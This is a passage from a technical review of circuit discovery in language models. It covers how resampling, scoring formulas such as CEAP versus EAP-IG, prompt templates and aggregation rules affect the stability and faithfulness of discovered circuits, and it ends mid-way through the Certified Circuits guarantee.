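This comparison probably understates the effect of resampling. When Mahale fixed the prompts, the other six choices still varied and produced nearly all of the disagreement. His statements are also coarse, so a new sample could replace many edges without changing which layers dominate. The result does show that using the same prompts is far from enough to make two analysts agree. However, the comparison covers one model and one task, and circuit size explains much of the disagreement, which falls to 27.5% among circuits of the same size.

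Low overlap matters less if the different circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found pairs of circuits with a Jaccard index as low as 0.37 that produced equivalent outputs. Within each model, overlap barely correlated with how well one circuit could replace another. They conclude that stable structure can't be distinguished from noise in the search using a single ACDC run.

Mahale, by contrast, found little similarity in function. His circuits agreed 60% of the time on whether a given prompt came out right or wrong, barely more than chance would produce given their accuracy. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because he varied the method as well as the prompts, and about a third of his circuits had only 10 edges. But they do mean that the Jaccard index alone can't show whether resampling has changed the explanation. Researchers also need to run both circuits on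 the same prompts and compare their answers.

### A more stable score

Some of the instability may come from the scoring formula. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes conductance-based EAP (CEAP) as an alternative to EAP-IG. Conductance comes from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), which extended integrated gradients from a model's inputs to its hidden neurons. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) then showed how to compute it with ordinary gradient operations.

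Both methods move the input from corrupted to clean in n small steps. Let aₖ be the activation on an edge after k steps, and gₖ the slope of the metric M with respect to that activation at the same point. For k from 0 to n − 1, the scores are:

EAP-IG score = (aₙ − a₀) · (1/n) Σₖ gₖ

CEAP score = Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

EAP-IG weights every step equally, even one in which the activation hardly changes. CEAP multiplies the slope at each step by the change in activation during that step. With infinitely many steps, the CEAP score becomes the integral ∫ (∂M/∂a) da along the path the activation follows.

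The two scores differ when an activation saturates. Suppose that two edges carry activations a and b, and that the metric is:

M = min(4a, 4) + 3b

Over two steps, a jumps from 0 to 1 and then stays there, while b rises evenly from 0 to 0.5 to 1. The slope for a is 4 at the start and 0 once a has reached 1. These numbers are invented:

| Edge | Activation at steps 0, 1, 2 | Slopes used | EAP-IG score | CEAP score | Fall in M if patched to 0 |
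|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1 × (4 + 0)/2 = 2 | 4 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4 | 4 |
| b | 0, 0.5, 1 | 3, 3 | 1 × (3 + 3)/2 = 3 | 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 3 |

EAP-IG ranks b above a, although patching a does more damage. It halves the score for a because it includes a slope from a step in which a did not change. CEAP gets both the order and the sizes right.

Wu and colleagues proved that conductance always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, whereas EAP-IG's formula can rank them incorrectly. Real networks also combine components in other ways, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct randing in those networks. It also doesn't prove that CEAP varies less between samples. Wu and colleagues suggest that better ranking probably explains the stability they observed.

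To measure that stability, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from a full dataset of about 10,000 for each task. They ran CEAP and EAP-IG on each subsample, then compared each method's circuits across all six pairs of subsamples. They tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on agreement, IOI and Greater-Than, and kept sentence templates separate because they had found that different templates activate different circuits. Across many circuit sizes, CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about the same amount. They plot the results as curves for each model and template and don't give an average gain.

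Stability improved, but faithfulness did not improve consistently. On GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached good faithfulness with fewer edges for nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods score edges while the whole network moves from corrupted to clean. When researchers test a circuit, they hold the excluded edges at their corrupted values, so the activations inside the circuit follow a different path. This mismatch could hide the benefit of a better score.

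### Variation between single prompts

A circuit can stay the same across samples and still work much better on some prompts than on others. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the original study. Under the original type of ablation, the percentage recovered varied by up to 50 points across the middle half of the prompts and reached tens of thousands of percent for a few outliers. They concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not for many individual prompts, and that very high scores might be balancing very low ones.

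The average score depended on how they measured it. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score, and the median was well over 100% for the version closest to the original hypothesis. Using activations from another prompt instead of mean ablation lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

The result also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated the percentage. Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave a substantially higher result.

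Wu and colleagues argue that the extreme scores come mostly from division by a number close to zero. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect on the metric divided by the full model's, and they measure unfaithfulness as its distance from 1:

unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's effect / full model's effect)|

Two invented prompts show the problem:

| Prompt | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Faithfulness | Unfaithfulness |
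|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 21 | 20 |

The circuit's error is the same size on both prompts, but its unfaithfulness is 200 times higher on B. Averaging the two ratios gives a faithfulness of 10.95. Averaging the effects before dividing gives 0.201/0.201, or exactly 1, because the errors happen to cancel. Wu and colleagues prefer to average first so that a prompt on which the model barely responds can't dominate the result. But a score of 1 also hides the circuit's errors on both prompts, which is the concern that Miller and colleagues raised.

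Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, to rule out the explanation that an averaged circuit suits some prompts better than others. Unfaithfulness still varied widely. In one template for GPT-2 small, with circuits of about 826 edges, most prompts had low unfaithfulness scores, but one scored about 20. The same prompt scored 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and around 80 with a larger circuit, so a low score on a single prompt can be a coincidence.

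Across the prompts in that template, those with high unfaithfulness tended to have a small effect in the full model, while the raw gap between circuit and model tended to grow with the effect. One would expect this if the extreme ratios come from dividing by a small effect. The same trends held for most templates in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, though they were less regular for Greater-Than.

The divisor is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that when the model responds strongly to a prompt, the most important edges contribute much more than usual, while the minor edges contribute about the same. When the response is weak, the minor edges therefore supply a larger share of the total, so a circuit of fixed size misses proportionally more of it, even if the gap is small in absolute terms.

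On IOI, near-zero effects also explain the outliers better than they explain the wide middle range. GPT-2 small almost always prefers the correct name, and by a wide margin on average, so few prompts should have a divisor close to zero. A few outliers can't move the middle half of a distribution very far, so some of the variation that Miller and colleagues found is probably a real difference in how well the circuit works. Reporting the raw gap for each prompt next to the average ratio would help separate that difference from variation caused by small divisors.

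### Cues that every sample contains

Repeated sampling can show which edges depend on the particular examples drawn. A researcher can count how often each edge appears across resamples and distrust the rare ones. *Certified Circuits* (2026) develops this idea into a formal guarantee. This method measures variance but can't detect bias, so if every prompt shares a cue, edges that depend on that cue will still appear consistently.

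On the agreement task, GPT-2 small's circuit had a Jaccard index of 1.00 under both the bootstrap and fresh datasets, and the circuit found on the original data consisted of a single edge. Since the search required a path from the input to the output, that edge must connect them directly, bypassing every attention head and MLP block. Such a circuit can work for the prompt "The keys", where the noun is the last token, but not for "The keys on the cabinet", where an attention head has to carry information from "keys" to the end of the phrase.

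Resampling also can't recover a cause that the method misses on every prompt. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose true circuit is known because researchers compiled it from a program. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries information about each character's position, which the program needs but is the same for every input. Patching therefore misses the edge however many inputs the researcher draws, while zero ablation reveals it.

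The subject–verb example needs different prompts rather than a different ablation. A few prompts with another noun between the subject and the verb would show that the one-edge circuit is incomplete. Testing ten thousand more nouns after "The" would produce the same circuit again.

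## Does a model use different mechanisms for different prompts?

When researchers repeat a circuit search with a different template, they often get a different circuit. The model may solve the task differently when the template changes, or it may have several mechanisms that work on every prompt, and each search may have kept a different one. Two papers from June 2026 favour opposite explanations. Wu and colleagues conclude that templates activate different circuits and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that circuits with little overlap can carry out the same computation.

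### The IOI circuit on prompts that should defeat it

Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as a simple algorithm that finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts that should break this algorithm. They took prompts in which John gives a drink to Mary and added "Mary was happy" after the opening clause. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm has no name left to output. They called this variant DoubleIO and a version with a third mention of Mary TripleIO.

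GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name, though by a smaller margin. The original circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The original circuit suppresses only John on DoubleIO prompts, where both names are repeated, because of how researchers test it. Its heads that detect repeated names receive input from only one token, the second "John" (S2), and the test replaces the activations on all other paths with averages. This erases the signal from the second "Mary", so the circuit registers only John as a repeated name. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking". The full model doesn't work this way. Its head L8H6 attends about equally to the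 two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to John.

To find out how the model solves these prompts, they searched again using Wang and colleagues' method. The new circuits reused all 26 nodes and all 110 edges of the original, and added only 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. These extra edges carry information from the additional mentions of Mary into heads already in the circuit. The new circuits recovered 77% of the model's logit difference on DoubleIO and 78% on TripleIO.

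This is good evidence of reuse, although the search started from the original circuit, which made reuse easier to find, and the variants keep most of the original sentence. The extra edges lead into the same heads at a different token position. Most automated methods build graphs that ignore position, so their graphs would probably show no change.

One result did point to a difference between prompts. On DoubleIO, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when the correct name came first in the sentence and 1.20 when it came second. Nainani and colleagues traced part of this gap to head L2H2, which attends mainly to whichever name appears first.

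### Prompt families

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that name order also affects the circuit on standard IOI prompts. They generated 3,000 prompts from 15 wordings and two name orders, ABBA and BABA. The correct answer is the first name in the sentence in ABBA prompts and the second in BABA prompts.

Their method, ACC++, traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model and needs no corrupted prompt. For each head that attends strongly from one token to another, it identifies the earlier outputs that caused the head to attend there. Before normalisation, the head's attention score is:

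score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d is the residual-stream vector at the token the head attends from, x_s is the vector at the token it attends to, and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. A standard matrix decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ. Because x_d and x_s are both sums of the outputs of earlier components, ACC++ can calculate how much each component contributes to them along these directions.

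Franco and colleagues use "signal" to mean one component's contribution along one direction. ACC++ ranks the signals and removes them, highest-ranked first, until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the procedure repeats for the heads that produced them.

They grouped the resulting circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, and wording had no clear effect. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped mainly by wording, and name order had little effect. In Gemma-2 2B, neither pattern was clear. The groups were generally easier to tell apart by their circuits' signals than by which heads and MLP blocks the circuits contained.

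Whether a model uses the same mechanism for ABBA and BABA prompts depends on the level of detail. The name mover L9H9 copies the answer to the output in both, but it receives different signals. In a typical BABA circuit, L9H9 finds the answer because four heads mark it as the second item in a pair. In ABBA prompts the answer comes first, so L9H9 has to use more general cues about parallel structure.

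Different heads can also do similar work in the two circuits. The signals that reach L3H2 in the BABA circuit closely match those that reach L4H7 in the ABBA circuit. Comparing only which heads are in each circuit would miss the difference at L9H9 and might count L3H2 and L4H7 as a difference.

These descriptions of what the signals mean are tentative because a language model wrote them. When Franco and colleagues used another model to check a large sample, 63% of the descriptions for GPT-2 small and 31% of those for Gemma-2 2B passed a statistical test of whether they fit the signal's strongest examples better than random text. ACC++ explains only why heads attend where they do, and it doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal.

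### Two template groups with almost no shared edges

Wu and colleagues also found a circuit for each prompt, but they used CEAP, their more stable version of EAP-IG. For each task, they scored every edge separately on each of 1,000 prompts from different templates. They then chose the circuit size at which unfaithfulness averaged less than 0.2 and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

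The templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise in the individual circuits can't explain the low overlap between groups, since it would have lowered the overlap within groups too. Circuits also depended on the template for the Greater-Than and IOI tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

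Wu and colleagues conclude from this that a circuit found on some templates may not explain the others. No dataset can include every template, because people can phrase a task in an unlimited number of ways. This also matters for controlling a model by editing a circuit. In one example, a circuit taken from one prompt should have promoted plural verbs, but when they patched it on another prompt, the model favoured singular verbs.

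They argue that a person would solve all these prompts with one algorithm, so a model that uses several is storing redundant ones. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that activate the same circuit, but acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to decide which templates belong together.

One possible remedy is to train models with very few nonzero weights, which earlier research had found to produce smaller circuits. A model with less capacity might have to use the same circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this on existing sparse models with two coding tasks. Different templates still activated different circuits. These circuits overlapped more in sparser models, but so did the circuits for different tasks, by a similar amount on one of the two tasks. The sparse models may therefore be reusing the same neurons for several algorithms without merging the algorithms.

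Less drastic changes to the prompt have smaller effects. For example, when Méloux and colleagues paraphrased prompts, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.80. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied prompts that ask a model to rate text. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data. Also renaming the prompt's field labels lowered the edge overlap by another 10 to 25 percentage points. In the worst case, the overlap fell to roughly the level found between different tasks.

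A model can use many of the same components even when the prompt's format changes a lot. According to *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), prompts that give examples and prompts that give instructions share an average of 73% of the heads that the paper links to a task.

### Different circuits, one computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the template fixed and varied only how common the tokens were. The model's task was to copy a token from earlier in the text. Each prompt has five random tokens, a target token, ten more random tokens, and then the first five again, and the model should output the target. The rule is the same for common and rare tokens.

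They divided words into four frequency bands using counts from the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. A control condition sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each of the five conditions, they drew three datasets and ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

At first the circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. Only 27% of the edges in an average Pythia-1.4B circuit appeared in all five conditions.

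To test whether these differences mattered, they started with the edges found in all five conditions. They added edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the original condition

A value of 1 means that the added edges help equally everywhere, and a value near 0 means that they help only on the band they came from. The results were:

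| Model | Jaccard index within a band | Jaccard index between bands | Gain on original condition | Gain on other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points | 0.94 |
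| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points | 0.97 |

The same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization" because the circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in function.

They describe the added edges as specific to one band. But in all five models, adding these edges closes the whole gap between the common edges and the complete circuit on the original condition, so the test seems to have added every remaining edge in the circuit, including those that several bands share. In effect, it shows that complete circuits lose only 2 or 3 points of accuracy on average when tested on another band.

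The loss is larger than that average in one direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rare words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the larger rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. This is consistent with a shared mechanism that needs additional edges for rare words, but the circuits aren't fully interchangeable.

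### The shared core and the interchange test

The edges found in all five conditions weren't enough by themselves. In Pythia-1.4B, they kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But the edges found in three or more conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one condition had 0% accuracy by themselves, and around 90% of them appeared in only one of the three runs for that condition. This is the best evidence that most of the apparently specialised edges were artifacts of the search.

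In the interchange test, which doesn't depend on the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual-stream vector at the last token of one prompt and put it into a prompt from another band. If the two bands use compatible representations, the model should output the first prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

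However, these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the final layer in three of the five models. The vector should already contain the answer by then, so the test shows that the answer takes the same form in every band but gives less evidence about how the model found it.

### Could the method detect two mechanisms?

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether the test could detect specialisation by building a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant the model should copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

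Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads damaged copying but not memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the opposite. In the usual analysis of these six, the Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so edges from one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct. A pretrained model might contain mechanisms that share more components, and those would be harder to separate.

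They also repeated the main analysis on subject–verb agreement, with prompts that put a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Across three frequency bands, transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99. A core of edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only Pythia-410M had a statistically reliable advantage on the original band, and it was just 1.9 percentage points. The larger circuits for rare words did not reappear, which suggests that they were specific to the copying task.

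The study also covers only one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation. It keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together, so it can't detect when the model uses the same edge at different positions on two bands. It also can't detect different features inside one component, which is where Franco and colleagues found the difference at L9H9. On the copying task, the smallest advantage on the original band that it could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

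The results also depend on the type of ablation. On the copying task, circuits did slightly better on their original band in all five models, but this advantage disappeared under zero ablation. However, zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, so any difference would have been hard to detect. Under mean ablation, Pythia-1.4B's transfer efficiency fell to 0.66, though its advantage on the original band wasn't statistically significant.

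### Testing edges or whole components

Whether a circuit seems to transfer also depends on which edges the test keeps. If the search selects three of a head's 50 outgoing edges, an edge-level test keeps only those three, while a source-level test keeps all 50.

For the edges common to all five conditions, Bayat Makou and colleagues measured accuracies of 12–62% at the edge level and 51–99% at the source level. The gap between the two levels ranged from 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M to 85 in Pythia-1.4B.

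This can make a transfer test too easy to pass. If a circuit found on one template lacks an edge that another template needs, a source-level test may restore that edge because the edge starts at a selected head. The circuit would then seem to work on both templates, although an edge-level test would show that it fails on the second.

### Why low overlap isn't enough

Suppose a model has four edges that it always needs and six pairs of interchangeable edges, where either edge in a pair is enough on every prompt. A search will remove one edge from each pair, and a small difference between datasets can determine which one. Searches on two datasets could therefore each return ten edges but share only the four that are always needed. The two circuits would contain 16 distinct edges and have a Jaccard index of 4/16, or 0.25, even though no edge is specific to either dataset.

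A difference in size between two circuits also lowers the index. If a circuit of 100 edges lies inside one of 250, the index is only 0.4. The search method can also affect the index more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits made of whole components. Circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

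To show that a component is input-specific, researchers have to measure its effect on both kinds of prompt. If two edges are interchangeable, researchers would have to remove one first, then check whether the other matters on one dataset or both.

High overlap isn't enough either. L9H9 belongs to the circuit for both name orders, but it finds the answer by different cues.

### Do the two sides conflict?

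The studies on the two sides mostly address different questions. Wu and colleagues and Franco and colleagues changed the sentence structure, which can change where the relevant words are and which cues identify the answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were, and there is no obvious reason for that to change the algorithm the model uses. The first two studies mainly compared what the circuits contained, while the third tested whether circuits worked on other inputs. A model could easily use one mechanism for both common and rare words but several for different sentence structures.

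Wu and colleagues take low overlap between circuits as evidence that the model uses redundant algorithms, but Bayat Makou and colleagues show that low overlap can occur when the circuits do the same thing. However, the lowest average index that Bayat Makou and colleagues found between bands, 0.37, is still far from the almost complete separation that Wu and colleagues found between two groups of agreement templates. To tell whether the model uses different algorithms for those two groups, we would need to know whether a circuit from one group works on the other.

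*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* comes closest to answering it. The 136 pairs in its transfer test came from 32 variants of four tasks, which differed in sentence structure, difficulty or the kind of words. Each circuit consisted of the top 5% of edges, and it failed if its faithfulness was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than the measured noise. Across GPT-2 small and two larger models, the results were:

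| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a named box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

These results support both sides. Every pair of circuits transferred on repeated-sequence completion, which is close to Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task. On IOI, where Franco and colleagues found prompt families, only three of 21 pairs transferred in both directions. Some failures to transfer were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts asking about the first box in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts asking about the eighth box.

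Overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. It was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, but there were only seven of these.

The study doesn't fully settle whether the model uses different mechanisms. Its noise estimate came from resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't measure how much a second circuit from the same variant would have differed. Any shortfall above the noise counts as a failure, so a failure may be small. When only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

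### An experiment that could decide

The most direct test would use Wu and colleagues' two groups of agreement templates. Researchers would draw several datasets from each group, find a circuit on each dataset, and run every circuit at edge level on new prompts from both groups. If circuits worked on new prompts from their own group but failed on those from the other, that would be strong evidence of different mechanisms. If they worked equally well on both, the near-zero overlap would probably mean the model has interchangeable routes.

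The researchers would need to compare each circuit's output with the full model's, as well as with the correct answer. Otherwise, an artefact like S2 hacking could look like successful transfer. They would also need to remove each circuit from the full model and run the model on the other group's prompts, because a circuit may be able to do the task on those prompts even though the model normally relies on something else.

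A single circuit found on a mixture of both groups can combine two mechanisms and still have high faithfulness on each group, so it would not show whether the model uses different mechanisms for them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* showed this with two unrelated tasks, addition and finding the object in a box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

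## How can varied data separate stable components from accidental ones?

A circuit found on a mixture of prompts can contain components that matter for only one kind of prompt. To identify them, a researcher has to measure how much each component matters for each kind of prompt, and then use a rule to decide from those measurements which components to keep.

### Pooling, intersection and voting

The usual rule is pooling, which averages a component's effect over all prompts and keeps the component if the average passes a threshold. Wu and colleagues trace this practice to the assumption that a model uses a single circuit for each task, which an average over enough samples will find. Intersection is a stricter rule, which finds a circuit on each template and keeps only the components that appear in every circuit. Voting keeps those that appear in most of the circuits.

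The three rules can give different results for the same measurements. In this invented example, each number is the drop in logit difference when a researcher ablates a head. The threshold is 0.3, and under the voting rule a head must pass on at least three of the four templates.

| Head | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Template 4 | Average | Pooling | Intersection | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
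| Steady | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Specialised | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | keeps | drops | drops |
| Noisy | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.225 | drops | drops | keeps |

Pooling ranks the specialised head above the steady one, and a threshold of 0.55 would keep only the specialised head. Intersection and voting both drop the specialised head, although its effect is real and the largest in the table. Dropping it is right for someone who wants to know what the model does on every template, but leaves out the most important head for template 1. The noisy head has no true effect and passed three times by luck.

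Intersection removes noise best, but it also loses the most real components. Suppose that each template's average has a standard error of 0.5, and compare a head whose true effect is 0.5 on every template with a head that has no effect:

| Rule | Chance of keeping the real effect | Chance of keeping the head with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 79% | 12% |
| Voting, three of four | 57% | 7% |
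| Intersection | 18% | 0.6% |

Even with four times as many prompts per template, intersection would keep the real effect only 39% of the time. With ten templates instead of four, this would fall to 9%. Adding templates therefore makes intersection discard more real causes unless each template also gets more prompts.

Interchangeable components make the problem worse, because each search may keep a different one. This may be why the edges shared by the Pythia copying circuits weren't enough by themselves.

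Statisticians have long used similar rules to choose variables for a regression. *Bolasso* (2008) applies the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, to bootstrap resamples of a dataset and keeps the variables that the lasso selects in every resample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's *Stability Selection* (2008) instead runs the selection on random subsamples and keeps the variables selected in a large enough share of them. According to *Variable selection with error control* (2011), a particular attraction of stability selection is its upper bound on the expected number of false selections, which helps the researcher choose the threshold for that share.

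These methods resample a single dataset, so they can't replace a vote across templates. If a dataset contains equal numbers of prompts from the four templates above, a large resample will also contain about a quarter from each. The specialised head will average about 0.6 every time and win every vote. The researcher has to test each template separately to find out that the head is specialised.

### Edges that change sign

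A component's effect can also change sign between samples. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the same task. Scores were positive on some samples and negative on others for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% of edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

To filter these edges out, they drew ten bootstrap resamples, scored every edge on each, and calculated a confidence interval:

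mean score ± 1.96 · (standard deviation of the scores / √10)

The filter kept an edge only if its whole confidence interval lay on one side of a fixed threshold. This is more lenient than it looks, because the intervals are about three times too narrow. The spread of scores across bootstrap resamples already estimates the standard error, so it should not have been divided by √10. For example, an edge with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 gets an interval of 0.008 to 0.032 and passes a threshold of zero. Without the division, the interval would be −0.019 to 0.059 and the edge would fail.

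Filtering out unstable edges can make a circuit better at the task but a worse description of the full model. The benchmark described in *MIB* (2025) measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and summarises it with two scores. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards circuits for favouring the right answer. The second is the area between that curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the full model, including doing better than it. On the benchmark's validation data, the filter improved the first score in all six combinations of model and task but worsened the second in four of them. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, the distance from the full model rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

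### Invariance as evidence of a cause

There is a more ambitious argument for varied data, which is that stability across conditions can itself reveal a cause. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed this idea for data from several "environments", such as different experimental settings. Their basic model is:

Y = μ + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + … + ε

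Here Y is the target, each X is a possible cause, and ε is random noise. If the equation contains all the direct causes of Y, the coefficients and the noise distribution should stay the same in every environment, as long as nothing interferes with Y itself. If a variable merely predicts Y, its relation to Y may change across environments.

Suppose that each unit of rain raises a river by two units, and a gauge measures the river's level. Other influences on the river have a variance of 1 in two towns. In the first town, rainfall and the gauge's errors also have a variance of 1. In the second, rainfall has a variance of 4, and a faulty gauge has errors with a variance of 17. The slope of river level on rainfall is 2 in both towns, but the slope of river level on the gauge reading falls from 0.83 in the first to 0.50 in the second, because errors make up more of the variance in the faulty gauge's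 readings. This change in slope shows that the gauge reading predicts the river's level without causing it.

The method tests every set of candidate variables for this kind of stability, then returns the variables that all the accepted sets share. In the example, it accepts only the set containing rainfall alone. If the two towns had identical conditions, it would accept every set, including the empty one. The sets would then share no variables, so the method would return no causes.

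Peters and colleagues also applied the method to gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the experiments than in the ordinary data. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so YPL273W is a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

The analogy with neural networks is loose. Peters and colleagues were most interested in settings where careful experiments are impossible, but researchers can set any activation in a network and observe the output. They can use patching to show directly that a head affects the output on a given prompt, so they don't need to infer this from stability.

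Testing for invariance also selects the wrong parts of a network. The direct cause of the logits is the residual stream after the last layer, which the model converts to logits in the same way on every input. This residual stream therefore passes the test perfectly, but identifying it doesn't explain how the model arrived at its output. The heads in a circuit mostly affect the logits indirectly, through later layers. Peters and colleagues point out that indirect causes need not have a stable relation to the target, so the test can reject these heads.

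A component can be a cause even if its effect changes between templates. The model above gives each cause a fixed coefficient, but a head's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The specialised head raises the logit difference by 2.4 on template 1, so it is a cause there. We can therefore use patching to test whether a component matters at all, and compare templates to see how widely it matters.

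As in invariant prediction, the environments still have to differ in the right way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes a similar point about a type of sparse autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in these pairs, the autoencoder's features can't represent them separately, no matter how many more pairs of the same kind are added.

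### How *Certified Circuits* works

*Certified Circuits* builds a guarantee on top of voting. It works with any search method that takes a dataset and returns a circuit:

1. Delete each example in the dataset at random with probability p_del.
2. Run the search on what remains.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times from the original dataset, and count how often the search selects each component.
4. Mark a component as "in" if the probability of selecting it is above a threshold τ, and "out" if the probability of leaving it out is above τ. Otherwise, abstain.

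The final circuit contains only the components marked "in". If τ = 0.95 and the selection probabilities were known, a component the search selects 97% of the time would be in, one it selects 2% of the time would be out, and the method would abstain on one it selects 70% of the time.

In practice, the method estimates the probabilities from 1,000 runs, so it requires more than a 95% vote. It tests thousands of components at once and allows only a 0.1% chance that any of its decisions is wrong. For an image model with 3,840 candidate components, the threshold is roughly 980 votes out of 1,000.

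The researchers scored each image once and reused the scores, so a thousand runs of the search took only 2.42 seconds, compared with 1.01 seconds for a single ordinary search. This shortcut suits methods that average a score over examples, but it wouldn't work for ACDC, which has to test each edge again after removing others.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to any dataset within r edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. The radius r is:

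r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

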